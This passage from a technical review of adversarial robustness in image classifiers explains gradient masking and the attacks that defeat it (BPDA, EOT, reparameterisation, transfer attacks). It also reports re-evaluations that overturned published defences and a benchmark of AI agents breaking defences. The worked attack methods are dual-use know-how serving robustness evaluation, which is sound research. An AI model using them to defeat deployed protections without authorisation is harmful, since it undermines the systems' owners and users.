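where the λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. This is the measure behind the earlier figure of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary network's region. Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class score about 10. (The earlier figure of roughly 20 for natural images comes from a different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples.) Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts exponentially more images as cats than people do. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment.

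Regions this large leave every image close to a wrong class. In a simplified model where the regions are ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random image to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters each span more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

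If this account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues found this correlation across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, but even in the most robust ones the regions have a dimension of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, most samples look like noise, but samples from the classes with the lowest-dimensional regions, such as deer (80), show recognisable animals.

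The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy still has a score of 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become much more robust while a region hardly shrinks. The sampling method may also create part of the pattern. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to random noise reaches the 0.9 threshold, and the samples remain almost pure noise, which fills nearly all dimensions by itself. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, against 95% or more for ordinary networks, so it may select a smaller region for them.

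Salvatore and colleagues write that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. This is a fair description of ordinary networks, but the 727 invalid images contradict it for the most robust network. Otherwise the two accounts mostly concern different errors. About 28% of the record network's failures under attack are on images that people can no longer read reliably, so improving the network should not remove them. The other 72% are on images that still show the right object, and misalignment may be a cause. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that more and better generated images may reduce misalignment by bringing the network's regions closer to the real data, but the scaling law implies that progress this way would be very slow. They also propose training networks directly to have lower-dimensional regions. None of the 18 networks was trained this way, so the fitted plateau may not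 apply to this method.

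## Why an attack can fail on a network that is not robust

The robust accuracies compared so far mean little unless the attacks used to measure them searched the perturbation ball well. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a defence can defeat it by making that gradient zero, random or misleading, without reducing the number of adversarial inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences at one machine-learning conference relied on it. They name three types of masked gradient (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding) and give a way round each.

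### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding colours to a few levels.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.57, 0.33), and the defence rounds each to the nearest 0.1 before a linear classifier computes the score

s = 2q_1 − q_2 − 0.75.

Here q is the rounded image, (0.6, 0.3). Its score is 0.15, and a positive score means the network predicts the true class. Moving x_1 from 0.57 to 0.56 leaves q_1 at 0.6, so the score doesn't change and its slope in x_1 is zero. The slope in x_2 is zero for the same reason. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so it stays where it started.

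An adversarial image nevertheless exists within a radius of 0.03. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) finds it as follows.

1. Run the forward pass through the real defence, including the rounding.
2. In the backward pass, replace the rounding with a smooth function that resembles it. Rounding barely changes the image, so the identity function, whose slope is 1, will do.
3. Take the usual sign step with the resulting gradient, return to the ball and repeat.

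In the example, the backward pass now gives slopes of 2 and −1, so the attack lowers x_1 and raises x_2. The table shows two steps of 0.015.

| Steps taken | Image | Rounded image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.57, 0.33) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.15 |
| 1 | (0.555, 0.345) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.54, 0.36) | (0.5, 0.4) | −0.15 |

BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because its gradients are only approximate. The smooth function must also replace the original only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

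### Random defences and EOT

Some defences resize each image at random or switch off random neurons, so each gradient describes only one random draw. Suppose that raising a pixel changes the loss at a rate of 3 in 40% of draws and −1 in the other 60%. The average rate is 0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but the gradient from a single draw gives the wrong direction 60% of the time.

An attacker can overcome this randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker draws the randomness several times, computes a gradient for each draw, averages the gradients and takes one sign step. This works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. With ten draws, the average in the example has the right sign about 83% of the time. Athalye and colleagues also used ten draws to defeat a defence that drops random neurons. The defence's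 designers had tested it with a single gradient step.

EOT can also help when the network is deterministic but its loss jumps up and down over tiny distances. The network by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack did much better than the gradient-based attacks, is an example. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) averaged over 2,000 random points near the image and allowed more steps. On 100 test images, this lowered the network's accuracy from 67% under the original attack to 9%. Auto-PGD without the averaging lowered it to 35% with the cross-entropy loss and 28% with the DLR loss.

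### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences clean each image before classifying it, for example by running an optimisation loop. The backward pass multiplies together the slopes of all the steps in the loop. If each of 100 steps scales the gradient by 0.8, about 2 × 10^−10 of it remains. If each scales it by 1.2, it grows by a factor of about 80 million.

BPDA applies here too, since the cleaned image resembles the original. The alternative, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation, is to search over different variables. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the cleaning loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then writes the image as h(z) and adjusts z using the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier. This gradient doesn't pass through the loop.

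This depends on the loop leaving h(z) unchanged. One defence replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest output of an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's outputs. A perfect search for the nearest output would have left these digits unchanged, but the actual search was imperfect and altered them. The researchers then used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of digits.

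Newer defences clean images with diffusion models. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, traces one recent failure to incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps. The remedy is to differentiate those steps correctly.

### Numerical and software errors

Masking can occur in a network without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They ran PGD against one, a ResNet-20, on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. The gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000, because the network's output probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to exactly those values. A linear classifier trained on the same images never had this problem.

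Changing the attack's loss fixes this failure. Mahmood and colleagues adapted Croce and Hein's DLR loss to two classes, where there is no third logit for the denominator. The resulting loss is close to the difference between logits that Carlini and Wagner used.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale the logits first. The basic version divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the earlier two-class example with a margin of 20, this reduces the margin to 1 and raises the wrong class's probability from about 2 × 10^−9 to 0.27. They also derive the best margin to rescale to. For two classes, their formula gives about 1.28, which makes the gradient less than 4% larger than a margin of 1 does,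 so rescaling to 1 already provides most of the benefit.

An attack can also fail because of software errors. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last image it produced, even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

### A smooth front end, and attacks on a simplified copy

Severe masking can also occur without rounding, randomness or long loops, which are visible in a defence's design. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced it in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the front end on attacked images for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. The front end is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients pass through.

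The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The second row is for a group of three such networks, one of which is chosen at random for each query.

| Network | Clean | 50-step PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice among three | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end hardly changes the image, so the attacker can ignore it when computing gradients. This is the BPDA column. A transfer attack uses the same fact in a simpler way:

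1. Make a copy of the defended network without the component that masks the gradient.
2. Run a strong attack, such as Auto-PGD, on the copy.
3. Give the resulting images to the complete network and count its errors.

Boytsov and colleagues also built a random group from classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255. It scored 90.8% under AutoAttack's attacks, about 17 points above the best *RobustBench* entry, but only 18.2% under a transfer attack. The version of AutoAttack for random networks contains only gradient-based attacks, so a high score under it, such as the one Habibi and colleagues measured, is weak evidence of robustness on its own.

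A transfer attack can itself be too weak if the copy differs too much from the original. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that includes JPEG compression. On images made by attacking the undefended network, the defended network's accuracy was still 51% or 70%, depending on the loss. Attacking through the real defence with BPDA reduced it to about 1%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes a partly discrete network and attacks it through a smooth version. The smooth version is a poor approximation, so the paper also uses Square Attack and reports the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves.

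### Tests that expose a weak attack

An evaluator who doesn't know where the masking comes from can still check whether the attack behaves as it should.

- Without any limit on the perturbation, accuracy must fall to 0%, because the attacker could replace the picture with plain grey or with a picture of something else. Accuracy also must not rise as the radius grows, since the larger ball contains the smaller one.
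- Iterative attacks must beat single-step ones, because they can correct their course. If FGSM wins, PGD has probably got stuck.
- Attacks that use gradients must beat those that don't. A white-box attacker has all the information of a black-box attacker and more, so a loss to Square Attack or to random sampling means that the gradients are not helping.

Sabre is a defence that failed after a critic fixed one line of its code. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes a reply from Sabre's designers that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. That is a weak excuse, since an attacker who knows the weights can still use a gradient-free attack.

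Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran such tests on a range of CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255, except in the column for attacks with no limit. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates slopes from the network's outputs at random nearby points.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD without limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
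| PGD training at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training with clipped gradients | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The last network fails the first test, and SPSA narrowly beats PGD on it. Doubling the radius reveals the problem with the FGSM-trained network, because its accuracy under FGSM rises to 88.5%. The network with clipped gradients passes all three tests, yet PGD still overstates its robust accuracy by at least 11.5 points. Passing the tests therefore does not show that the attack found every adversarial input it could have. Gomes proposes another warning sign, a large gap between FGSM and the strongest attack, which identifies this network.

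Failing a test doesn't prove masking either. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on ten images for each of five robust networks from *RobustBench*. It failed on two to five images per network, and they called the published evaluations unreliable. However, Gomes's unlimited PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on two of the same networks, those of Carmon and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, so at least some of the failures came from how Auto-PGD searched.

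Yes-or-no tests also miss partial masking. Gonçalves and colleagues checked that their A3 module kept its advantage as attacks grew stronger and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones. They concluded that the module does not rely on masked gradients. Yet the earlier comparison with AutoAttack showed that the module's rescaling at test time mainly weakens PGD.

### Attacking a network built to be broken

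All these tests look for odd results on a network whose true robustness nobody knows. Carlini and colleagues had suggested trying an attack on a deliberately broken model, which is known not to be robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this suggestion into a procedure that keeps most of the defended network.

1. Choose a test image and keep every layer of the network except the last.
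2. Draw random points well inside the ball around the image, and one or more on its surface.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner points one label and the surface points another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new network. Every surface point is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
5. Give a random search about as many tries. If it succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the task was too easy to be informative.

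An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. One succeeded on only 4% of images because a normalisation layer in the network kept updating during the attack. Freezing the layer and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the attack's success rate to 100%. The same changes reduced the real defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

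Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because the rebuilt network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the task harder. A pass shows that the attack can find an adversarial example planted in this way, but the examples in the original network may be harder to find. Zimmermann and colleagues present passing the test only as a necessary condition.

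### Canaries planted during training

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant their probes before training. A canary is a training image with a deliberately false label. They first train a reference network and compute

m(x) − ε Σ_i |∂m/∂x_i|

for each image, where m is the margin over the runner-up class. This is the worst margin in the ball if the network is linear there. The images with the lowest values become canaries, and each takes its runner-up class as its false label. After training the defended network, Jung and Szyller keep the canaries whose false label it has learned and use PGD to push them back to their true class.

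With PGD training and canaries making up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the network learned 67.4% of the false labels. The attack restored the true label for 91.1% of those canaries within 8/255, while an ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.8% of correctly classified test images. For TRADES, these two attack success rates were 64.3% and 38.7%. Jung and Szyller moved the TRADES canaries closer to the boundary with their true class and retrained, and after two rounds the recovery rate was 73.8%.

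Jung and Szyller interpret the gap as evidence of weaknesses that average accuracy conceals. But a mislabelled horse is still surrounded by pictures of horses with the right label, and training on those pictures favours classifying nearby points as horses. Jung and Szyller's comparison supports this objection. When they picked images and false labels at random for TRADES, the attack still recovered 52.3% of the canaries that the network had learned, so about half of the gap appears without any search for weak spots.

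Canaries are also a poor test for gradient masking. The test by Zimmermann and colleagues guarantees that an adversarial example exists, but there may be no point within the radius of a canary that the network assigns to the canary's true class. If PGD fails to find such a point, the network may be robust there or the attack may be too weak.

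## Robustness claims revised after stronger attacks

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly re-attacked published defences and measured lower robust accuracies than the original papers reported. An attack gives only an upper bound on true robustness, so the lowest figure is the closest to the true value. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which summarises this history, lists only adversarial training and certified defences as having withstood adaptive attacks.

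### The defences of 2018

The table compares claimed and revised accuracy for five of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested, and includes two versions of one of them. The radius is 0.031 (about 8/255) except for cascade adversarial training, where it is 0.015.

| Defence | Images | Claimed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
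| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The defences in the last two rows are both forms of adversarial training, and their robustness claims held. Against PGD training, the new attack was slightly weaker than the one Mądry and colleagues had used.

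Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding has no useful gradient, so its designers built a special attack for both training and testing. BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function in the backward pass, found far more adversarial images than their attack did. The designers' own results already looked suspicious, because images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack had left it at 80%.

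An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding was 17 percentage points less accurate under attack than a network trained with PGD without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. When Athalye and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained network, it provided no extra robustness.

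### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

In 2018, about a third of new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. By 2020, nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had made robustness claims reliable. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

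Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences, each to illustrate a different idea, and all thirteen failed. Because the defences were selected this way, the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. However, the researchers chose them before knowing the results, and reported every result.

The stronger attacks needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to fit their own. Others had maximised a loss that doesn't measure whether the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy can have this problem. Suppose that at one point in the ball the true class has a probability of 0.3 and the other nine classes share the rest equally. The prediction is right and the loss is 1.20. At another point the true class has a probability of 0.4 and a single rival has 0.6, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.92. An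 attack that perfectly maximises the loss would return the first point and fail.

One of the thirteen is the network by Xiao and colleagues that Square Attack had shown to be less robust than claimed. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, making the output jump. The designers intended these jumps to make gradients useless to an attacker.

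Several of the thirteen papers also claimed that their method worked best when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, for the same reason as with thermometer encoding.

### Smaller losses for adversarially trained networks

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and a version that used slightly more computation did so in all but one. For 13 networks the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

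Adversarially trained networks lost accuracy too, but usually only a few points. The network of Carmon and colleagues went from 62.5% under their own PGD attack to 59.53% under AutoAttack. The TRADES paper reported 56.61%, and Wu and colleagues later measured 53.08% under AutoAttack for a similar network. Drops of this size are normal when a good attack is replaced by a stronger one. The other defences in the 2018 table lost between 33 and 50 points.

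Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues stress that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Later cases support both points. AutoAttack exposes many false claims with little effort, but it still overestimates the robustness of some defences by 50 points.

### TRADES runs that overestimate robustness

Adversarial training can also mask gradients, even when it uses an iterative attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds. The table shows two of these networks.

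| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The network with the higher PGD accuracy is only about half as robust as the other. Its accuracy is more than 16 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD, a sign of masked gradients.

Li and colleagues then trained ten networks for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The results below are for a learning rate of 0.1, and β is the weight on the stability term of the TRADES loss.

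| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem for β = 3 with batches of 128, but not for β = 1. The best-known TRADES results use β = 6, so the problem mostly doesn't affect them. The claim that TRADES with β = 1 beats PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy is more doubtful, because it was tested only with PGD attacks. However, that claim is about CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues found the problem less often.

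The likely cause is the TRADES loss, which rewards a network for giving similar predictions on the clean and the attacked image. The network can achieve this either by becoming stable or by making the training attack fail. In some epochs of an unstable run, accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, so the attack was helping the network classify them. Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training looks much the same.

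To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues measure how much further the loss would rise from the attack's final point x' if its slope stayed constant. With g for the gradient at x', and ignoring the limits on valid colours, this is

ε Σ_i |g_i| − Σ_i (x'_i − x_i) g_i.

Suppose an attack on a single coordinate has a radius of 0.03 and stops after moving 0.01, where the slope is still 20. The formula gives 0.03 × 20 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.4, so the attack stopped too early. The result is zero at the edge of the ball if the slope points outwards. It is also zero whenever the gradient vanishes, so this measure cannot detect masking by rounding. When the value exceeds a threshold, Li and colleagues add random noise to the training images to help the network recover. Some unstable runs recover without it.

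### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and clean accuracy above 90%, without adversarial training. The defence passed AutoAttack. When they started from a blank image and altered it so that the network would classify it as a cat, cat-like shapes appeared, which usually happens only with robust networks.

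The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds random noise to each. It then attaches a small classifier to several layers of the network and combines their logits by a rule called CrossMax:

1. In each layer, subtract the highest logit from all the others, so that the layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
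3. For each class, output the k-th highest score among the layers. The released code uses k = 3.

Consider an example with three layers, two classes and k = 2. Two layers have higher logits for "cat" than for "dog", at (5, 3) and (4, 3), and an attacker has pushed the third layer's logits to (0, 20). The first step gives scores of (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), and the second step leaves them unchanged. The second-highest score is 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is still "cat", whereas a plain average of the logits would give "dog".

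The same rule hides information from an attacker. The dog score of −1 comes from the second layer, so a small change in the first layer doesn't affect it, and the gradient through that layer is zero. PGD gets no gradient signal from progress in the first layer until the order of the layers changes.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images ten times each. They first ran a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that checks whether an attack can find planted adversarial examples. The attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of images, below the 95% needed to pass. They then built a stronger attack step by step.

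| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD with the same copy and EOT | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| + larger radius at the start | 15.3% | 16.0% |
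| + 1,000 steps in total | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in measured robustness came from computing the attack with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then testing the resulting images on the unmodified defence. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, these images should have failed against it. The random noise also mattered, so the final PGD attack averaged up to 100 gradients per step. The Auto-PGD attack started at three times the permitted radius, dropped to twice, and spent the last 40% of its steps within the permitted radius.

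The 10.9% was measured on 100 images, so the choice of images alone gives it an uncertainty of about 3 points, which is small compared with the fall of 51 points. Zhang and colleagues could not test the strongest versions in the original paper, some of which add adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

The first report of this attack was wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the radius of each stage from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore be ten times the permitted 8/255, or about 0.31. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.212 apart, so in principle the attack could have turned some images into real images of another class. Fort found the bug. Four of the critics then corrected their attack and merged their report with an independent evaluation by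 Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had also broken the defence.

The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original images and the original defence. This is a sensible practice for anyone trying to lower a defence's reported robustness, and it would have prevented the first mistake.

### SABRE and its four releases

SABRE filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against SABRE, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. A leading security conference accepted the paper in 2024.

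Nicholas Carlini, in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of SABRE's reported results were impossible. SABRE reportedly kept 92.66% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image a uniform grey. On a set of spoken commands, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

The reason was in the evaluation code, which used BPDA to replace the filter's gradient with that of the identity function, even though the real gradient was usable. Carlini restored the real gradient by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The designers responded with new code three times.

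| Release | Why PGD failed | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The test discarded a usable gradient | Restore it | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Use BPDA for that step | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | PGD steps raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

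The second result comes from a network that Carlini had to train himself, because the designers had not yet released theirs. For handwritten digits, SABRE's second release rounded every pixel to black or white, and the attack succeeded on 21% of images. Earlier work had measured a 13% attack success rate against such rounding without any filter, so here SABRE did worse than rounding alone.

The designers first said that they had accidentally left the rounding out of the original code and that the defence needed it. They later removed the rounding and said that the new version matched the original experiments, which contradicts their first statement. The fourth release also failed to reproduce the original paper's figure of 93% under PGD, giving 100% instead.

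### Purification defences

SABRE and PixelDefend are purification defences, which clean an image before classifying it. In a comparison, Habibi and colleagues list the best-known purification defence that uses diffusion models, by Nie and colleagues, at 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) note in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim later defeated this defence. Lee and Kim also proposed an improved version, listed at 70.47% in the same comparison, but tested it only with the attack that had broken the original. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that diffusion purification collapses once an attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness, even when the defence takes a majority vote over several purified copies.

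Räber and colleagues studied a simpler kind of purification, in which the defender compresses and decompresses each image. They attacked it with PGD using the real gradient and with several adaptive methods, including BPDA with a neural network trained to imitate the compression. On ImageNet at 8/255, a ResNet-50 defended with JPEG compression had 0.24% accuracy. Compression models that fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaf textures, did better. With one of them, accuracy was 8.60% with realism turned down and 21.18% with it turned up.

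Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes attacks harder and that masked gradients do not explain the difference. The pattern is consistent across their models, but they used only ten PGD steps unless they stated otherwise, whereas the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" needed hundreds. The 21% is therefore a loose upper bound, and even at 21% the defence fails on almost four images out of five.

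### MeanSparse: a small gain with masked gradients

A claim is harder to judge when the defence adds only a little to a network that is already robust. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) inserted an extra operation before every activation function in the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, without further training. They report that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

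The operation works on each channel of a layer separately. It uses the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and output = a otherwise.

Suppose μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2. Feature values between 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.5, and all others stay unchanged. The idea is that values near the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. The slope is zero inside this band, so the gradient does not reflect the jump in output from 0.5 to 0.71 when a feature moves from 0.69 to 0.71.

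Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operation masks gradients. To check whether the gain was real, they ran two kinds of additional attack on a much smaller network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

| Attack on the ResNet-18 | Without MeanSparse | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 49.12% | 50.37% | 51.36% |
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |
| 50-step PGD | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
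| Best adaptive PGD | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |

Square Attack does not use gradients, so its lower success rate is some evidence of a real gain. The evidence is weak because Square Attack misses many adversarial images. Even on the unmodified network, it leaves accuracy 8 points higher than Auto-PGD does, so it can't show whether a disputed gain of one or two points is real.

The adaptive attack penalises changes to any feature that lies inside the band on the clean image, which steers PGD towards features that MeanSparse does not block. It doesn't restore the missing gradient, and it also penalises pushing a blocked feature out of the band, where the output would jump. Accuracy under this attack was only about 0.3 points lower than under ordinary PGD.

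The paper omits two simpler attacks: BPDA with the identity function in the backward pass, which suits an operation that changes its input so little, and a transfer attack from the original record network without MeanSparse, which is publicly available. It also reports no adaptive test on the network that produced the headline figure. The A3 module described earlier, whose rescaling at test time mostly weakened PGD, shows that a gain of this size can come largely from masking. Until someone runs these attacks on the large network, 73.71% is the safer figure for what adversarial training has achieved.

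### A 2026 claim without adversarial training

The network of Habibi and colleagues shows a much larger gain, which needs explaining. It uses random starting states and scored 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that synchronise with their neighbours, and it was trained only on unattacked images.

In further tests by Habibi and colleagues, accuracy was 76.10% under PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, and 81.81% under Square Attack. PGD uses gradients and Square Attack does not, so PGD should lower accuracy more if the network's gradients are useful. However, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 70.59%. This attack used no information about the oscillator network, yet it lowered accuracy 6 points further than AutoAttack did with full access. The white-box attacks must therefore have missed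 many adversarial images. Habibi and colleagues concede that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

An obvious next step is to build a closely related copy that is easier to attack, for example with a fixed starting state or fewer oscillator updates, and transfer adversarial examples from it to the original model. This approach worked on "Ensemble everything everywhere". The white-box tests also averaged only 5 or 20 random draws per step, compared with up to 100 in that case. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%, which is another reason for caution. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators hold each other in place more firmly. Two-dimensional oscillators may instead merely be harder to differentiate through, and the published tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

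### AI agents that break defences

Most of these attacks combine known techniques, so an AI agent might be able to carry them out. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real research code and on rewritten versions from a self-study course. The agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

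The benchmark described in an earlier version of the paper by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) contains 51 real implementations and 24 exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the permitted radius. The agent breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half of the clean accuracy. A perfect score may be impossible under this rule, because some of the defences use adversarial training. For example, the wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept just over half of its clean accuracy under their attack, so it would count as unbroken.

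The best agent in that version, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got the defence to run in a usable form in 31 of the 51 cases. It obtained gradients in 22 cases, and got a single-step attack to work in 13 and an iterative attack in 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. No agent that reached the last stage and encountered masked gradients recognised and repaired the problem.

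These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how many of the same defences a current agent could break.

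## How to prove that a trained network is robust

The robust accuracies in the last section depend on the attacks used to measure them. A verifier removes that dependence by bounding the margin over the whole perturbation ball.

### The minimum margin

For an image x with true class y, the verifier's target is

m* = min over x' in B(x) of min over i ≠ y of ( z_y(x') − z_i(x') ).

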